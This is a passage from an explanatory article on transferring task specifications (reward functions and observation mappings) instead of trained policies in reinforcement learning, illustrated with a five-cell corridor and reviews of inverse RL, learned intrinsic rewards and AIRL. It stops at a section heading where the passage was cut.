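# Transferring task specifications instead of policies in reinforcement learning

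## What can be carried from one environment to another

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Engineers have used it to play video games and to make legged robots walk. They often want the same task done under different conditions, such as with a heavier robot, on a slippery floor, or in a larger building. They usually reuse the trained agent, or part of what it has learned. Less commonly, they transfer only the task specification, meaning what the agent observes and what earns it reward, and train a new agent from scratch.

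### The parts of a learning problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), gives the usual list of its parts. A state s is a complete description of the environment at one moment, and an action a is something the agent can do there. The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, these days usually a neural network. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less when it is below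 1.

Most of what follows can be illustrated with a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a goal in cell 5. The agent starts in cell 1 and has two buttons, left and right. Each press moves it one cell unless a wall blocks it. The episode ends at the goal or after 100 presses. The reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal takes four presses and returns 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Stepping back and forth once on the way adds two presses and lowers the return to 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The best policy is to press right in every cell.

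An agent rarely receives the whole state. The observation mapping φ turns the state into the agent's input. In the corridor, φ could report the cell number, or it could be a cruder wall sensor that reads "wall on the left", "wall on the right" or "neither". With the wall sensor, cells 2, 3 and 4 look the same to the agent.

Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, call the pair I = (φ, R) an interface. Their system, LIMEN, uses a language model to search for φ and R at the same time. They separate the interface from the success metric F, which scores a finished policy over whole episodes. In the corridor, F is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal in time. In one of their tasks, random sideways pushes hit a simulated four-legged robot, and an episode counts as a success if the robot stays up for all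 500 steps with an average displacement under 10 centimetres. The training reward R instead gives a number at every step, and its designer may add bonuses and penalties that aren't part of the definition of success.

An interface turns an environment into a learning problem, which Jaswal and colleagues write as M_I = (O, A, T_φ, R). O is the set of possible observations, A the set of actions, and T_φ the dynamics as they appear through φ. They call this the induced MDP, which is slightly too generous because the next observation can depend on more than the current observation and action. Suppose the corridor agent has the wall sensor, reads "neither", and presses right. The next reading will be "wall on the right" only if the agent was in cell 4, rather than cell 2 or 3. The probability of that reading therefore depends on the agent's history, and even on its policy. An agent that always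 presses right passes once through each middle cell, so it gets the right-wall reading after one in three of these presses, whereas an agent that keeps returning to cell 1 almost never gets it.

*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that the process induced by φ need not be Markov, and that its dynamics may vary with time and with the agent's policy. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which merging only two states makes both transitions and rewards depend on history. When φ hides part of the state in this way, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, and the best policy may need a memory of past observations. In the definition of Jaswal and colleagues, R depends on the full state rather than the observation, so an agent can gain or lose reward because of facts it cannot perceive.

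### Four things to take along

Suppose training in the five-cell corridor has gone well. Any of the following could now go to another corridor.

- The policy weights. These are the trained network or, in a corridor this small, a table with "right" written in four places. Using them in the target environment with no further training is zero-shot transfer.
- Learned features. On the way to its decision a network computes intermediate quantities, perhaps one that grows as the goal gets nearer. Representation transfer keeps the layers that compute them, and a fresh output layer learns which button to press.
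- The reward function. This is one line of code: 1 on entering the goal, otherwise 0. The network is new, and its inputs are whatever the target environment supplies.
- The whole interface. The same line goes along with the code for φ, for instance "report the cell number". The network is again new.

Research on transfer has mostly dealt with knowledge that training produces. In an example with two versions of a simulated two-legged runner, Zhu and colleagues list what could be transferred between them as an expert's recorded runs, a learned model of the physics, a teacher's policy and a teacher's value function (its estimate of future reward). They include the reward function among the things that may differ between source and target. Elsewhere, their survey covers reward shaping, which adds a term to the reward to give the learner outside knowledge.

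### What survives which change

Source and target can differ in any part of the MDP or in the equipment around it. The table lists five changes to the corridor. In the table, φ reports the cell number unless the wall sensor is mentioned.

| Change | Policy weights | Learned features | Reward | Whole interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed controls | Useless: the agent presses itself against the left wall | Usable if they encode position | Usable | Usable |
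| Longer corridor, goal at the new far end | Unreliable past cell 4; fine with the wall sensor | Unreliable past cell 4 | Usable if the code names "the last cell" and not "cell 5" | Same condition, and φ must have an output for the new cells |
| New sensor in place of the cell number | Useless without a translation | Input layers useless | Usable if the trainer can still compute it | Reward usable; φ needs rewriting |
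| New learner (another algorithm or network) | Still run as they are, but cannot initialise a different network | Tied to the old network | Usable, perhaps slower to learn from | Usable, perhaps slower to learn from |
| New goal | Work only if the new goal lies on the old route, as cells 2 to 4 do | Usable if they encode position | Useless, unless it reads the goal's location from the state | φ usable if it still shows enough; reward as in the column to the left |

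Much in the table depends on how the specification is worded. "Add 1 in cell 5" and "add 1 in the last cell" are the same reward in the source, but only the second makes sense in a corridor of nine cells. "Deduct 1 for each press of the left button" also leads to the same behaviour in the source, but with reversed controls it trains the agent to stand at the wrong wall. Jaswal and colleagues seem to have had this kind of failure in mind, since they prompt the language model to compute everything from the current state and not to hardcode constants specific to one environment.

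The new sensor poses a different problem because it may not supply the inputs φ needs. Their observation programs take structured simulator variables, such as exact positions, and they acknowledge that a real robot may not have these. A frozen φ is then still well defined, but it can't run on the robot. A reward needs to be computable only during training, which is often easier to arrange.

Carrying a reward to another environment makes least sense when the goal is new, and much of the transfer literature studies that case. For example, *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a task as a particular reward function on a given MDP, so a new task changes the reward and leaves the rest of the environment the same. Reward transfer addresses the opposite case, in which the goal stays the same and the dynamics change.

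In every row, the whole interface survives a change only if its reward does. Transferring φ along with the reward adds a way to fail, but it also means that nobody has to design the agent's inputs again.

### Interface transfer as a procedure

The phrase "we transferred the interface" can mean several things, so it helps to fix a procedure.

1. Freeze φ and R exactly as they were in the source, constants and scaling included.
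2. In the target environment, start a new policy from random weights and train it on φ's output and R's scores.
3. Score the trained policy by F in the target, and average over several training runs with different random seeds.

The result is E_ξ[F(A_RL(M′_I))], where M′ is the target environment, A_RL is the training algorithm, and ξ is the randomness in initialisation, training and the environment. Reward transfer uses the same procedure but keeps R fixed and takes φ from the target environment.

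The jumpstart, one of the usual measures of successful transfer listed by Zhu and colleagues, is how well the agent performs before any training in the target environment. This procedure cannot produce a jumpstart because the policy starts with random weights. Any benefit from the interface has to appear later, in the time the agent needs to reach a given level of performance or in the level it finally reaches.

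It is also easy to freeze too little. An interface in this sense covers observations and rewards, but engineers make other choices that affect learning just as much. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, removed such choices one at a time from simulated robot tasks, retrained, and scored every policy in an environment with none of the hand-made help. On their humanoid task, the full design scored 7,554. The score was 5,237 with a sparse reward in place of the designed one, 705 without the rule that ends failed episodes early, and 67 with raw motor torques as actions. For a four-legged robot, however, dropping the early-ending rule made almost no difference (−43 against −45). Still, if the action space or the termination rule changes between source and target, a drop in F may come from that change rather than from φ or R. Park and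 colleagues also complain that many published works describe the finished environment but give no repeatable procedure for recreating it on a new robot or task.

Some recent work defines the interface differently. In *Designing Observation and Action Models for Efficient Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, language models design the observations and actions together. That is reasonable, but "interface" below means only φ and R.

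### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who report that a specification "still works" in a new environment may be claiming any of three things.

One condition is that the reward still ranks behaviour correctly. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) separates a weak version of this, in which two rewards agree on which policy is best, from a strong version, in which they agree on the order of all policies. Suppose the corridor's reward were 10 for reaching the goal plus 0.1 for every step that begins in cell 1. Walking straight to the goal is still best, with a return of about 7.4. But an agent that never leaves cell 1 collects about 1.0, while an agent that reaches the goal in one episode out of twenty and otherwise wanders around the middle gets less than 0.5, even though the second agent is better by the success metric.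 Training in complex environments usually stops short of the optimum, so the order among mediocre policies matters in practice.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a precise definition of the weak version. A learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of those dynamics, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward falls at most ε short of the best possible return under the true reward. The definition covers only optimal policies, so applying it would not reveal the problem with the wanderer.

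A different claim is that the observations still suffice to act well: some policy that sees only φ(s) can do about as well in the target as a policy that sees the state. In the original corridor the wall sensor passes this test, because "always press right" needs no sensor at all. Now reverse the buttons in cell 3 and nowhere else. The reward is as correct as before. But the agent must press right in cells 2 and 4 and left in cell 3, and all three cells give the same reading. No fixed response to "neither" gets it through. If it always presses right, it shuttles between cells 2 and 3 until time runs out. An agent with memory could count its steps, so sufficiency depends on the kind of policy as well as on φ. (Jaswal and colleagues gave their gridworld agents a recurrent network, which has such a memory, and their robot agents a plain feed-forward one.)

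The remaining claim is that the interface still makes learning fast. A reward can rank every policy correctly and still be nearly impossible to learn from. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) describes the corridor's type of reward, 1 at a goal state and 0 elsewhere, as the simplest available but very difficult for the agent, which has to stumble on the goal by random exploration before it gets any signal. In the corridor, an agent that presses buttons at random needs n(n − 1) presses on average to cross n cells, which is 20 presses for five cells, 72 for nine and 2,450 for fifty. With episodes of 100 presses, the agent in the fifty-cell corridor will almost never see a reward, so training fails even though the ranking and the observations are both fine.

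The score F of a retrained policy depends on all of this. A high score is decent evidence for all three claims, at least for that learner and training budget, but a low score could mean that any of them is false or just that the target task is harder.

### The argument from succinctness

The argument for transferring a reward function long predates the term "interface". Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Copying the expert's policy would be more direct, but they wanted the reward function because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

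In the corridor, a policy table needs four entries for five cells and forty-nine for fifty, while the reward stays at one line. More importantly, the optimal policy depends on both the reward and the dynamics, so reversing the controls changes every entry in the table but leaves the reward unchanged. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a more practical example, in which a reward learned from one car's driving in one city might be used to train a policy for a different car in a different city.

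This argument is about the right reward, which is hard to find. Ng and Russell themselves name degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that a large set of rewards fits any observed behaviour. The Gradient mentions the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, for which every policy is optimal. Such a reward is succinct but carries no information about the task. Potential shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state to the reward, creates the same ambiguity in a subtler way.

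*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some pairs of environment and task, no reward that depends only on the current step captures the task. For example, suppose an agent can start in any cell and its task is to press the same button in every cell, either left or right. If always pressing left and always pressing right are both optimal, then both buttons are optimal in each cell, so every policy that mixes them is also optimal. No such reward can make only the two allowed policies optimal.

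Jaswal and colleagues extend the idea from rewards to observations. They changed the physical parameters of two robot tasks and trained new agents using the interfaces their search had found for the original tasks. The new agents still learned something, so the researchers suggest that the search had captured some task-relevant structure beyond the original parameters. They write that they transfer "what the agent observes and optimizes" rather than a policy or a representation. They also see an advantage in their interfaces being readable programs rather than learned embeddings.

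Extending the claim from rewards to observation mappings needs a separate argument. Under Ng and Russell's view, the reward defines the task, so the true reward stays the same when the dynamics change. An observation mapping, however, is a judgement about what a learner needs to know to do the task, and reversing the buttons in one cell was enough to change what the learner needed to know.

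## Choosing between reusing a policy and reusing a reward

In the succinctness argument, the reward defines the task, so it should be the same for every learner. But in two of the main experiments that compare reusing rewards with reusing policies, the researchers transferred rewards they had tuned to help a particular learner. Such a reward can carry more useful knowledge than the task's own reward, but it is more likely to stop helping when the learner changes.

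### Rewards that evaluate and rewards that guide

A reward function usually has two jobs. The designer uses it to judge the agent's behaviour, and the training algorithm uses it to change that behaviour. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed searching for a separate reward to do the second job. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), state this as a formula, which later work calls the optimal reward problem:

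r*_A = arg max_{r ∈ R_A} E_{M∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), M⟩} [F(h)]

Here A is the learner, R_A is a set of candidate rewards, and P is a distribution over environments M. When A trains on reward r in M, it produces a history h of everything that happens in its lifetime. F is the success metric that scores this history, and is called "fitness" by analogy with evolution. The brute-force solution is to train new agents on each candidate r in many environments, average their scores, and keep the r with the highest average as the internal reward.

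In the 2009 experiments, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps in a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. F is the number of steps on which the animal isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't directly raise F, but a thirsty animal cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards on an agent that used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The best reward deducted 0.05 for each step the agent was hungry and thirsty, but only 0.01 for each step it was hungry and not thirsty. This difference gave the agent a reason to drink, but when the difference was much larger, the agent drank so often that it ate too little.

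The water's corner changed from one lifetime to the next, so the reward could not encode its location. The reward captured only that drinking helps, which was true in all the environments. Each agent had to learn the route to the water for itself.

An optimal internal reward never scores worse on average than a direct translation of F, if that translation is among the candidates. But the optimal reward r*_A depends on the learner A, and the best reward for one learner may be a poor one for another. For example, if a planner in the five-cell corridor looks two presses ahead from cell 1, its search doesn't reach the goal, so it rates both buttons equally. A small bonus for entering cells it hasn't visited lately would get it moving. A planner that looks four presses ahead reaches the goal in its search from cell 1 and needs no bonus.

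The training conditions matter too. In another grid experiment, Singh and colleagues kept the learning algorithm fixed and had agents open boxes to get food. When food was available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps, the best reward gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box. When food appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step lifetime, the best reward deducted 0.01 for a half-open box, a smaller penalty than the usual 0.05 for being hungry. Both rewards encourage opening boxes, but their values are quite different. Someone reusing an internal reward therefore needs to check whether the task is the same and whether the new learner has similar limits and a similar amount of time.

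### Predicting a good internal reward for the next task

Guo, Singh and Lewis built a transfer method on this idea in *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* (2013). Their agent faces a sequence of tasks and knows the rules of each one perfectly, but it can't plan far ahead.

The first environment is a 3-by-3 maze with three corridors. Food appears at the end of one corridor and moves to another when the agent eats it. A shelter breaks with probability 0.1 at each step and stays broken until the agent visits it. A task consists of two numbers: a bonus e for eating, between 0 and 1, and a penalty b for each step with a broken shelter, between −1 and 0. The agent chooses each move by simulating 500 two-step trajectories, so food in another corridor is usually beyond its horizon.

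To help it, the researchers add one term to the task reward:

R_internal(s) = R_task(s) + θ(1 − 1/n(s))

where n(s) is the number of steps since the agent last visited its current location. A positive θ encourages it to explore, which suits tasks where food matters most. A negative θ keeps it near the shelter. During each task, a gradient method adjusts θ to increase the task reward that the agent collects. When the task ends, the pair (e, b) and the final θ become a training example for a regression, which then predicts a starting θ for the next task. The agent thus carries forward a mapping from task rewards to internal rewards.

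Guo and colleagues ran 100 sequences of 200 tasks. The mapping agent did best whether tasks lasted 50, 200 or 500 steps on average, and an agent that planned with the task reward alone did worst. Keeping θ from the previous task worked better than starting from scratch when tasks were short, but worse when they were long. The mapping's relative advantage over starting from scratch also shrank as tasks got longer, because the gradient method had more time to find a good θ by itself.

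The mapping agent was compared with policy transfer in a second environment, a network in which routers pass packets to their neighbours. Policy transfer kept a library of old policies, picked a suitable one for each new task, and improved it with experience. The tasks differed in their rewards, in their dynamics (where packets tended to be going), or in both. The mapping agent performed best in all three cases. Policy transfer came second when only the reward changed, the case it was designed for.

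This is weaker evidence for carrying rewards across dynamics than it seems. When the dynamics changed, the researchers fed the new dynamics parameters into the mapping, so the agent received a newly predicted reward instead of reusing an old one. The internal reward also had a separate adjustable term for every combination of packet destination and outgoing link. As Guo and colleagues note, these terms can represent any policy. A reward that favors sending packets for node Q along a certain link is close to being a routing table. The mapping agent also planned with a tree search, while its rival used a different learning algorithm, so the two differed in more than what they transferred.

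### "What to do" and "how to do it"

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, ran a cleaner test. They trained a neural network, with parameters η, to serve as the internal reward for agents that start from random weights. Training has an inner and an outer loop:

1. Draw a task at random and create a policy with random weights θ.
2. Let the policy learn by policy gradient, which makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The policy trains only on the internal reward r_η.
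3. After every few policy updates, work out how a small change in η would have changed the policy, and through it the task reward collected over the agent's lifetime. Adjust η accordingly.
4. When the lifetime ends, discard the policy, keep η, and start again.

The gradient in step 3 is

∇_η J = E[G^life · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) · ∇_η θ]

G^life is the discounted task reward over the rest of the lifetime, which spans many episodes. The last factor measures how the policy's weights depend on the reward's parameters. It can be computed because each policy update is a differentiable function of the rewards. Differentiating through a whole lifetime would take too much computation, so the method differentiates through only five updates and uses a second network to estimate the remaining return. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) had used the same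 chain rule to learn a bonus during a single run on a single task. The later method restarts the policy repeatedly, so the reward has to work for new learners.

One test environment, Random ABC, is a 5-by-5 room with three objects. At the start of each lifetime of 50 episodes, object A gets a value between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward encouraged new agents to try A and C, avoid B, and then keep returning to whichever of A and C had turned out better.

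RL² and MAML, the two methods compared with the learned reward, both transfer policies. RL² trains a recurrent network that uses its memory to adapt to a new task, while MAML trains starting weights that need only a few updates. When nothing was changed, RL² beat the learned reward, and both policy methods did well from the first episodes because their policies could already move agents around the room. Agents trained on the learned reward had to learn to move around first, but they ended up about level with RL² and ahead of MAML.

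Zheng and colleagues then changed the agent in three ways. They swapped left with right and up with down, added four diagonal moves, and replaced the original actor-critic learner with Q-learning. The learned reward remained useful to new agents in all three cases. RL² and MAML did badly with the reversed controls, and the researchers could not apply them to the added moves or the new learner. They say a reward captures "what" the agent should strive to do, while a policy captures "how" it should behave. Knowledge of "what" takes longer to affect behaviour because it works only through learning, but it remains useful after changes that make the old behaviour wrong.

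This experiment tests the reversed-controls case from the corridor example, and the result was as expected. However, the case is fairly easy for the reward. Zheng and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that their reward scores changes of state rather than actions, so relabelling the buttons hardly affects it. The policy methods were not trained with reversed controls, and RL² might have learned to check for them if it had been.

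The learned reward also can't specify a task on its own. Its input is the agent's whole history, including every task reward received, so somebody still has to supply the task's own reward in a new environment. The network needs this history because the objects' values change between lifetimes, and performance fell sharply when its input was limited to the current step. The network adds guidance on how to explore and when to stop.

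### Learned update rules

Some researchers go further and transfer the learning algorithm itself. *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) presents MetaGenRL, which learns the objective function used to update a policy. A small recurrent network processes an episode backwards, using the rewards, the actions taken, the actions the current policy would take and estimates of future reward. It outputs one number, and the policy's weights are updated along that number's gradient. The researchers train this network on a population of agents in several environments, then freeze it and use it to train new agents in other environments.

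The frozen network contains no information about any particular goal. It can't observe the environment's state, and it takes the reward from whatever environment it is in. If the new environment has no reward function, the network has no reward to use. A learned internal reward is a special case of this scheme in which the reward is learned and the rule for turning rewards into updates stays fixed.

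The results resemble those of Zheng and colleagues. After training on a simulated running robot (Cheetah) and a moon-landing game, MetaGenRL scored an average of 2,363 on an unseen one-legged hopping robot. RL² scored 5, and PPO, a standard human-designed algorithm, scored 1,894. After training on Cheetah and the hopper, however, RL² scored 5,180 on Cheetah, while MetaGenRL scored 2,185. Transferring a more complete solution again worked better in a familiar environment. MetaGenRL did not reliably outperform human-designed algorithms. With the second training set, it scored 18 on the unseen moon-landing game, where PPO scored 187.

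Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, applied the approach on a larger scale, using agents that played Atari games. According to an accompanying commentary in Nature (2025), the algorithm they discovered beat human-designed ones on several unfamiliar tasks. This helps anyone who has to train a new policy, including after interface transfer, but they still have to specify the task.

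### When an inferred reward beats a copied policy

All these methods start with a known task reward. Often only expert demonstrations are available, and we can use them either to copy the expert's policy or to infer a reward. In *Learning from Demonstrations* (2013), Piot, Geist and Pietquin asked whether inferring a reward is worth the effort.

Their theory favours copying. Suppose a copied policy picks a different action from the expert's a fraction ε of the time, measured on the states the expert visits. Then its expected return falls short of the expert's by at most

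2 · R_max · ε / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. The corresponding bound for SCIRL, a method that infers a reward, has an extra error term and a constant that may be larger, so they conclude that on this analysis estimating a reward "only adds errors". But these are worst-case bounds, and they are very loose. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in their experiments, an R_max of 1 and an error rate of just 1%, the formula allows a loss of 200. No two policies can differ by more than that anyway.

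Piot and colleagues generated 100 random MDPs, each with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. They gave a copying method and two reward-inference methods between 50 and 500 steps of expert behaviour, then computed the best policy for each inferred reward. They also repeated the experiment with altered dynamics, in which each action could lead to the same states but with different probabilities. They left the copied policy unchanged and computed a new policy for each inferred reward under the new dynamics. As a benchmark, they included the original expert's exact policy, which is the best that any copying method could produce.

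| True reward | Same dynamics | Altered dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Random value for every state and action | Copying wins as demonstrations increase | Copying still wins, and the old expert policy loses little |
| Zero for at least 98% of state-action pairs | Inference improves; copying gets slightly worse, especially with few demonstrations | With enough demonstrations, inference beats even a perfect copy |
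| Depends on the state only | Inference wins | Inference beats a perfect copy, with fewer demonstrations |

The first row shows a limit of the succinctness argument, since the dynamics changed but the reward was still not worth reusing. Piot and colleagues suggest that when every action has its own immediate payoff, the best choice depends little on what comes later, so changing the dynamics hardly matters. When rewards are rare or depend on reaching certain states, the agent has to find a route, and new dynamics can change the best route. Most tasks that people describe by a goal, including the corridor, are of this second kind.

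The researchers computed the new policies with full knowledge of the altered dynamics, which favored reward inference because retraining was effortless and always succeeded. The experiment also leaves open when a reward inferred under one set of dynamics is guaranteed to be correct under another, which is a question of identifiability.

### A case where the old policy wins

Retraining a walking robot takes considerable computation. In *H-Zero*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to control several simulated humanoid robots, then fine-tuned it for robots outside the training set. For comparison, they trained policies for these new robots from random weights. The table gives average returns, with the number of training epochs on the new robot in brackets.

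| New robot | From scratch | Pretrained, no fine-tuning | Pretrained, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 53 (20,000); 52 (50,000) | 20 | 49 (1,000); 52 (2,000) |
| T1 | 48 (25,000); 49 (50,000) | 37 | 50 (500); 52 (2,000) |
| H1-2 | 47 (25,000); 51 (50,000) | 31 | 45 (500); 53 (5,000) |

The pretrained policy reached similar returns with roughly a tenth of the training or less. However, T1's forward speed was off by 13 cm/s on average after 500 epochs of fine-tuning, compared with 9 cm/s after 25,000 epochs of training from scratch, although both errors varied widely. By 2,000 epochs, the fine-tuned policy also had the lower speed error, at 8.2 cm/s.

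All the robots share a reward formula, with a few coefficients such as standing height adjusted for each robot, and a common format for observations and actions. Training a policy from scratch on a new robot is therefore close to transferring the interface alone. This eventually produced good walking, but training was slow.

Policy reuse was possible because Lin and colleagues removed the differences between robots that usually prevent it. A matrix maps each robot's joints to a standard list and fills the missing entries with zeros. Other constants flip joints that turn the opposite way and align their neutral positions. The reversed controls on which RL² and MAML failed would not be a problem here, since an engineer who knew about the reversal could undo it before the policy acts.

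The training set has to cover the new robot reasonably well, though. On Aliengo, a four-legged test robot standing upright, policies pretrained only on humanoids lasted at most 9% of an episode. Adding a different four-legged robot to the training set raised this to 70%, and a set that also included an extra humanoid reached 99%.

Pretraining itself took 50,000 epochs. If an epoch takes about the same compute in each case, and fine-tuning takes 2,000 epochs where training from scratch takes 25,000, pretraining saves compute overall starting with the third new robot. For a single new robot, reusing the interface and training from scratch would take less compute, unless a suitable policy already exists.

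### A decision rule

A policy and a reward can be reused together, and fine-tuning a policy requires a reward in any case. Lin and colleagues reused both. In practice the reward function usually has to be transferred, and the choice is whether to start training from the old policy's weights or from random ones.

1. **Check whether any training is possible in the target.** If not, reuse the policy. A reward can affect behaviour only through learning.
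2. **Check whether the old policy can run there.** New sensors or actions rule it out unless someone can translate them into the old format. If no translation exists, carry the reward and train a new policy.
3. **If it can run, fine-tune it briefly before giving up on it.** Its initial score can mislead: Adam went from 20 to 49 in 1,000 epochs. Start again from random weights if progress stalls. This is more likely when the task is to reach certain states and the new dynamics have changed the best way to get there.
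4. **Choose which reward to carry.** The task's own reward is the safer default. An internal reward may speed up learning, but its benefit depends on the learner and the training time, so it's worth running a few agents on the task reward alone to see whether it still helps.

If the reward has to come from demonstrations, the choice depends first on whether the dynamics will change. Copying the expert is simpler when the dynamics stay the same, and often works as well if demonstrations are plentiful. If the dynamics will change and success depends on reaching particular states, an agent trained on the inferred reward can reach those states even when a perfect copy of the expert cannot.

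## Learning a reward that stays correct when the dynamics change

In Piot and colleagues' experiments, a policy optimised for an inferred reward could outperform a perfect copy of the expert under new dynamics. It can do so only if the inferred reward is correct in the new environment. As Ng and Russell warned, many wrong rewards also fit the expert's behaviour, and their errors may not show until the dynamics change.

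### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

Some of the ambiguity is in the reward's scale, since doubling every reward doesn't change what the expert does. Researchers remove part of this ambiguity by assuming that the expert acts slightly randomly. An entropy-regularised expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, and a temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. Its best policy picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking a in s. Researchers can then infer how much better one action is than another from how often the expert picks each.

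Even so, one kind of ambiguity remains. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the optimal policy stays the same when a designer replaces the reward r with

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, and the potential Φ can be any function of the state. It doesn't change the best policy because the added terms cancel along a trajectory. Each step adds γΦ(s′) for the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount after discounting. In the long run only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the dynamics are unknown.

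Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. A reward over states and actions has |S| × |A| values. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1 in each state, so the policy supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers. The missing |S| numbers correspond to the values of Φ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite several proofs that anyone who knows an entropy-regularised expert's exact policy, the dynamics and the temperature can recover the reward up to a shaping term.

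### A shaping term in the corridor

If the potential in the five-cell corridor is the cell number and there is no discounting, the shaping term is the new cell number minus the old one. A step to the right earns +1, a step to the left earns −1, and a push against the wall earns 0. An agent that reaches the goal collects 4 from shaping and 1 from the task, however many detours it takes.

This reward can be stored as a formula or as a table. The formula subtracts the old cell number from the number of the cell the agent actually reaches. The table has an entry for every cell and button. In the original corridor, the right button always moves the agent right, so the entries for "right" are +1 in cells 1 to 3 and +2 in cell 4, where the press also reaches the goal. The entries for "left" are 0 in cell 1 and −1 in cells 2 to 4. The formula and the table give the same reward for every step the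 agent can take.

They disagree as soon as someone reverses the controls:

| Behaviour with reversed controls | Return from the formula | Return from the table |
|---|---|---|
| Press left four times and reach the goal | 5 | −3 |
| Press right 100 times against the left wall | 0 | 100 |

An agent that trains on the table will learn to stand at the wrong wall. The formula still works because it takes the new cell from the environment, while the table's entries have the old dynamics built in. Shaping is therefore harmless in itself, and an engineer who writes a shaping term by hand can keep it that way by computing it from the state the agent reaches. Zheng and colleagues' learned reward still worked when the buttons were reversed for a similar reason. Inverse reinforcement learning is riskier because it often produces a network that, like the table, assigns rewards to pairs of states and actions.

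### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues call a reward r′ disentangled, with respect to a true reward r and a set of dynamics 𝒯, if

π*(r′, T) = π*(r, T) for every T in 𝒯

where π*(r, T) is the optimal policy for reward r under dynamics T. This is stricter than ε-transferability, which allows a loss of up to ε. The definition takes the true reward for granted, so a reward that was wrong from the start can pass.

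Their remedy is to infer a reward that depends on the state alone. Such a reward has no entries for buttons, so it cannot favour "right" over "left" directly. Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record its steps.
2. Train a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a step came from the expert or from the policy.
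3. Update the policy so that its steps look more like the expert's to the discriminator.
4. Repeat until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart.

The discriminator has a special form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)], with f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The policy's reward in step 3 is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). If f could be any function of state and action, training would end with f equal to the expert's advantage function, which measures how good each action is compared with the expert's usual behaviour in that state. This reward is valid in the source, but it just encodes the expert's policy. In the corridor, it would favour the right button whatever the button did.

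Splitting f into g and h avoids this. The function h absorbs the shaping, and only g is transferred to the new environment. If the source environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g ends up equal to the true reward plus a constant, and h to the value function plus a constant.

Fu and colleagues also need the source dynamics to be decomposable. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from some common state. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

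The corridor passes only because of its left wall. From cell 2 the agent can reach cells 1 and 3, from cell 3 it can reach 2 and 4, and from cell 4 it can reach 3 and 5. This links the odd cells to each other and the even cells to each other. The wall links the two groups because an agent in cell 1 can either stay there or move to cell 2. In a ring of six cells with no walls, every press moves the agent from an odd cell to an even one or from an even cell to an odd one. Adding +1 to the reward in odd cells and −1 in even cells would not change the agent's behaviour, since it has to alternate between them. But if the new environment has a "stay" button, an agent could collect the extra +1 forever by staying in an odd cell.

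The paper also has a converse theorem, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend on the state alone. Read literally, this is too strong, because the formula in the corridor example depends on both the state the agent leaves and the one it reaches, and it still keeps the right optimal policy under any dynamics. The theorem is more useful as a warning about rewards that depend on states and actions.

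### How well AIRL rewards transferred

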